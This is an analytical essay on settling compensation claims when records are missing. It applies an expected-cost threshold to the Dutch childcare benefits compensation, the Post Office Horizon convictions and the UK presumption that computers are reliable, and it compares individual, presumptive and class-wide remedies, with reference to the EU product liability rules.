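Let *p* be the chance that a claim is true, C1 the cost of paying a false claim, and C2 the cost of refusing a true one. The expected cost of each choice is:

expected cost of paying = (1 − *p*) × C1

expected cost of refusing = *p* × C2

Paying is the cheaper choice when *p* × C2 is larger than (1 − *p*) × C1, which is the same as:

*p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If refusing a true claim is as bad as paying a false one, the threshold for paying is a 50% chance that the claim is true, which is the ordinary civil standard. If refusing a true claim is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%.

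In the earlier invented example, the office had never written to 100 of the 370 parents with no request letter in their file, so each parent's claim had a 27% chance of being true. Paying all 370 would mean 270 false payments. Refusing them all would mean 100 wrongful refusals, which are as bad as 900 false payments if each is treated as nine times as bad. The office should pay under that weighting, but refuse if the two errors are equally bad. If the mailing database has an entry for a parent's letter, the chance drops below half a percent and the office should refuse under either weighting.

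The figure of nine doesn't come from the formula. How much larger to make C2 is a political choice, but making it larger is reasonable because a parent who is wrongly refused may have lost a home and now faces disbelief for a second time, while taxpayers share the cost of a mistaken payment.

A generous rule can also attract invalid claims, which lowers the chance that any given claim is valid. If more than 630 further parents apply who have an empty file but no valid claim, the 100 valid claims make up less than a tenth of the total, and the formula no longer supports paying everyone.

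A missing record may itself be evidence, depending on why it is missing. The Dutch storage staff who destroyed the appeal files worked from box numbers, so they were as likely to destroy papers that helped the benefits office as papers that hurt it. The loss is therefore almost no evidence of who was right. The better argument for helping the parents whose files were destroyed is that the government caused the loss and the parents could not have prevented it.

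### The Dutch promise and the internal memo

On 2 July 2020 the Dutch government told parliament that parents would "always" get the benefit of the doubt if information was missing because the benefits office had stored it wrongly. A memo written eight days later, included in the Ministerie van Financiën notes on the destroyed files, narrowed this promise. Officials should first reconstruct what they could from the surviving records and then look for more with the parent. If the parent still lacked proof because the office had destroyed it, officials could accept a claim that fitted the rest of the evidence.

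The memo rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof, which would have required the office to accept every claim it could not disprove. It rejected this even for parents whose treatment had left no surviving information, because officials had always required enough evidence that a parent was entitled to compensation.

Suppose two parents say they gave the court their nursery invoices, which the office later destroyed. One has bank statements that show payments to the nursery, and the other has nothing. Under the memo, the office would probably pay only the first parent, but the promise, taken literally, would have it pay both.

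According to the memo, data protection law might no longer require the ministry to tell parents about the destroyed files, since the promise had removed the high risk to them, but there might still be political reasons to tell them. The legal argument is weak, because a parent who does not know that a file is gone may not know to ask for the benefit of the doubt.

### The €30,000 payment and the missing letters

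In December 2020 the government added a flat payment of €30,000 for each recognised victim. Staff first do a light test, looking for signs that the office treated the parent unfairly. If they find any, the parent gets the €30,000 before anyone has calculated the loss. A later full assessment examines the case year by year and includes a conversation with the parent. The parent receives the difference if this produces a higher figure, and keeps the €30,000 if the figure is lower. Parents who fail the light test can still have the full assessment.

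The recovery organisation went further than the memo on missing letters, the one point on which the office had to disprove the parent's claim. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's letter to parliament of 17 March 2026, staff needed a paper or digital copy of a request letter before they could conclude that the office had rightly cut a benefit for lack of a reply. If there was no copy and the parent said no letter had come, staff accepted the parent's account. Auditdienst Rijk notes that the main exception was for cases with a serious irregularity.

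The ministry knew it had no central register of letters for cases officials handled by hand, and it assumed that the records of mass mailings were just as incomplete. Before 2024, some staff objected that so many letters could hardly have gone unsent or undelivered, and someone mentioned in a warning that information about the letters existed. The organisation kept the policy or made only small changes. When auditors finally checked the mailing database, they found an entry for each request letter for the 130 parents in their sample.

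The state secretary decided that the database would not affect decisions already made. Parents keep their compensation unless they deliberately gave false information, or knew or should have known that they had no right to it. But staff will use the database when a parent objects to a decision. Leaving old decisions alone protects parents who have relied on the money, but it means that two parents with identical entries can get different results, depending on whether their cases are still open.

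The ministry also said it could not work out how many past decisions the database would have changed. Once staff had recognised a parent because of a missing letter, they did not look for other faults, and only a new assessment could show whether there were any. The rule saved a great deal of investigation, but it left no way to measure how often it was wrong.

By the end of 2025, 43,753 parents had been recognised, 63% of those who had registered. At €30,000 each, the minimum cost is about €1.3 billion, before larger individual awards, payments to children and running costs. Under the 2020 memo, a programme budget of €410 million was expected to cover the extra cost of the lost files. By March 2026 the full assessments were complete, and about 3,300 of the roughly 19,000 parents who had applied for additional damages had received a settlement or formal decision.

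Even if the disputed newspaper figure of 20,000 wrongly compensated parents were right, about 54% of the recognised parents would be genuine victims, far above a threshold of 10%. But that average can't justify paying every group of parents. If the database could have identified parents whose claims were almost certainly false, the office should have applied the threshold to them separately.

Parents seeking additional damages now start with a scheme that pays fixed amounts for events such as losing a job. They must make it plausible that the event happened, sometimes with documents and sometimes with just an explanation. The ministry generally presumes that the benefit recovery caused the event. This presumption doesn't automatically cover parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years, or whose case the office quickly put right. These parents must explain why the effect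 was so large, unless the office stopped the benefit while they were still using childcare, restoring the benefit took at least 12 months, or they were living at or below the subsistence minimum.

A parent who thinks the fixed amounts are too low can ask for an individual calculation. This takes longer and may produce a smaller sum, and the parent can't then go back to the earlier offer. The risk discourages weak claims for more money but may also deter parents with large losses and few documents.

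### The presumption that computers work

The Dutch rule on missing letters worked against the organisation that kept the records, but a rule in English criminal law can work in its favour. Courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the rule. A 1984 law had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended this.

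In the Post Office scandal, an accounting system called Horizon reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. The Post Office treated these figures as proof of theft or false accounting by subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 incorrect prosecutions.

The presumption leaves the accused to find evidence of a fault, which can be very hard for someone who does not control the system. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept audit data that included the keystrokes entered in each branch, but it charged the Post Office for some access to this data. Justice Fraser said in a 2019 judgment that cost was no reason for failing to obtain or disclose important evidence.

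The presumption alone may not have caused the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the campaigning journalist's website Post Office Scandal, says that, as far as its writer knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Judges and lawyers can assume that a computer is right without quoting it. The Post Office also withheld information about Horizon's faults, and the Court of Appeal relied on these disclosure failures when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Abolishing the presumption would therefore help defendants only if they could also obtain the system's records.

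### Quashing the Horizon convictions as a class

By January 2024, courts had overturned fewer than 100 of the Post Office Horizon convictions. Many people had not appealed, and old case papers had disappeared. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which automatically quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions. The Act covers offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting, allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 by people working in a Post Office branch that used Horizon. Scotland passed a similar law.

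Critics objected that Parliament was overruling the courts and would clear some guilty people. The Post Office had told ministers that it would expect to oppose more than 300 appeals. The government accepted that some of those cleared might be guilty, but argued that reviewing every case would leave innocent people waiting for years, and that some might die before their convictions were overturned.

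The threshold formula supports the government. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If leaving an innocent person convicted is ten times as bad as clearing a guilty one, Parliament should quash the convictions when the chance of innocence exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The Post Office's opposition to an appeal does not prove guilt, but even if everyone whose appeal it would have opposed was guilty, the share of innocent people would be far higher than 9%.

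The government also treated compensation separately from the quashing of convictions. To claim compensation, a person whose conviction the Act quashed has to sign a statement of innocence, and anyone who lies in it risks prosecution for fraud. This makes a false claim riskier, though it doesn't identify who was guilty.

Quashing convictions as a class also leaves people just outside the class to prove their cases one by one. The Act excludes prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters and was reviewing those cases slowly.

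The Act also does not cover people convicted on figures from Capture, a faulty program that branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, estimated that there were fewer than 30 such cases in a March debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The government had agreed to pay compensation but wanted the convictions to go through the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. The Post Office was opposing the first appeal, which concerned a woman who had died.

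### Where reform of the presumption stands

The presumption that computers work correctly remains in place. Parallel Parliament records that Baroness Chakrabarti first proposed bringing back the 1984 requirement to prove that a computer was working properly. A month later she proposed a narrower rule. Courts could accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it or nobody reasonably could, and would otherwise need to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The narrower rule would have spared prosecutors from proving that every telephone and camera worked.

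The government was mainly concerned about delay, because computer evidence appears in so many cases. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence this widespread should not be "above the law", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He noted that criminal trials in those countries had not come to a halt (Parallel Parliament). The letter gave no figures for how much time these checks take or how many errors they catch, so the comparison is incomplete.

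The minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts are meant to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and machine evidence. If a machine's statement depends on information a person entered, that law already requires proof that the information was accurate, but it expressly preserves a presumption that mechanical devices are properly set. The drafts would not change that presumption even if adopted. They were not part of *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most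 of which took effect on 5 October.

### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, is more favourable to people who lack records. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without showing that it was careless, but must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

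If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. For example, if an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose and its maker refuses a court order to hand over the pump's log, the maker has to prove that the pump was not defective.

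The duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has. A manufacturer that never kept a log can't disclose one, so the patient may have to rely on another of the directive's presumptions. A court can presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

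Most public benefit decisions fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so a parent could not use it to recover a stopped benefit. A parent who became ill might try to sue the software's maker, but would have to show that the software was unsafe, which is different from showing that the office applied an unlawful rule. The European Commission also proposed disclosure duties and presumptions for claims based on careless use of AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

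### Choosing between individual, presumptive and class-wide remedies

Under an individual remedy, each claim is decided on its own evidence. Under a presumptive remedy, a claim that meets a simple condition succeeds unless the office disproves it. Under a class-wide remedy, one decision covers everyone in a defined group. Parliament took this approach for Horizon, as did the Australian government when it cancelled the averaged Robodebt debts.

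| | Individual | Presumptive | Class-wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, often years | Faster if the condition is easy to check | Fastest once the group is defined |
| Cost | High for staff and lawyers | Less investigation, more false claims paid | Least investigation, but everyone in the group benefits |
| Typical error | Refusing true claims whose evidence has gone | Paying false claims that meet the condition | Including people who were not harmed and excluding victims just outside the group |
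| Incentive to keep records | Weak if the claimant must prove everything | Strong if a missing record costs the office money | Weak, because no single file affects the result |

The incentive to keep records can be large even if few people claim. Suppose keeping a copy of a letter costs €2, and one parent in 1,000 will later make a claim that only the copy could disprove. If the office must pay €30,000 when the copy is missing, not keeping it costs the office an average of €30 per parent (€30,000 ÷ 1,000). If the parent must instead prove that no letter came, the office saves €2 by throwing the copy away. The incentive to keep records is weaker if the treasury pays the compensation and the office pays for the storage.

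A class-wide remedy works best when one fault undermines every decision in the same way, as averaging did. It is harder to defend when some decisions rest on sound evidence and a reviewer could easily separate them from the rest. Deciding claims individually makes sense for large or unusual losses, as long as the person still has a realistic way to prove them.

Presumptions suit cases that differ but have gaps the office caused. The office should be able to rebut a presumption with any reliable evidence, not only a copy of a letter. It should also test the underlying assumption on a small sample before paying thousands of claims. The Dutch recovery organisation, for example, could have looked up 130 mailings in 2020, when changing the rule would still have affected most of its decisions.
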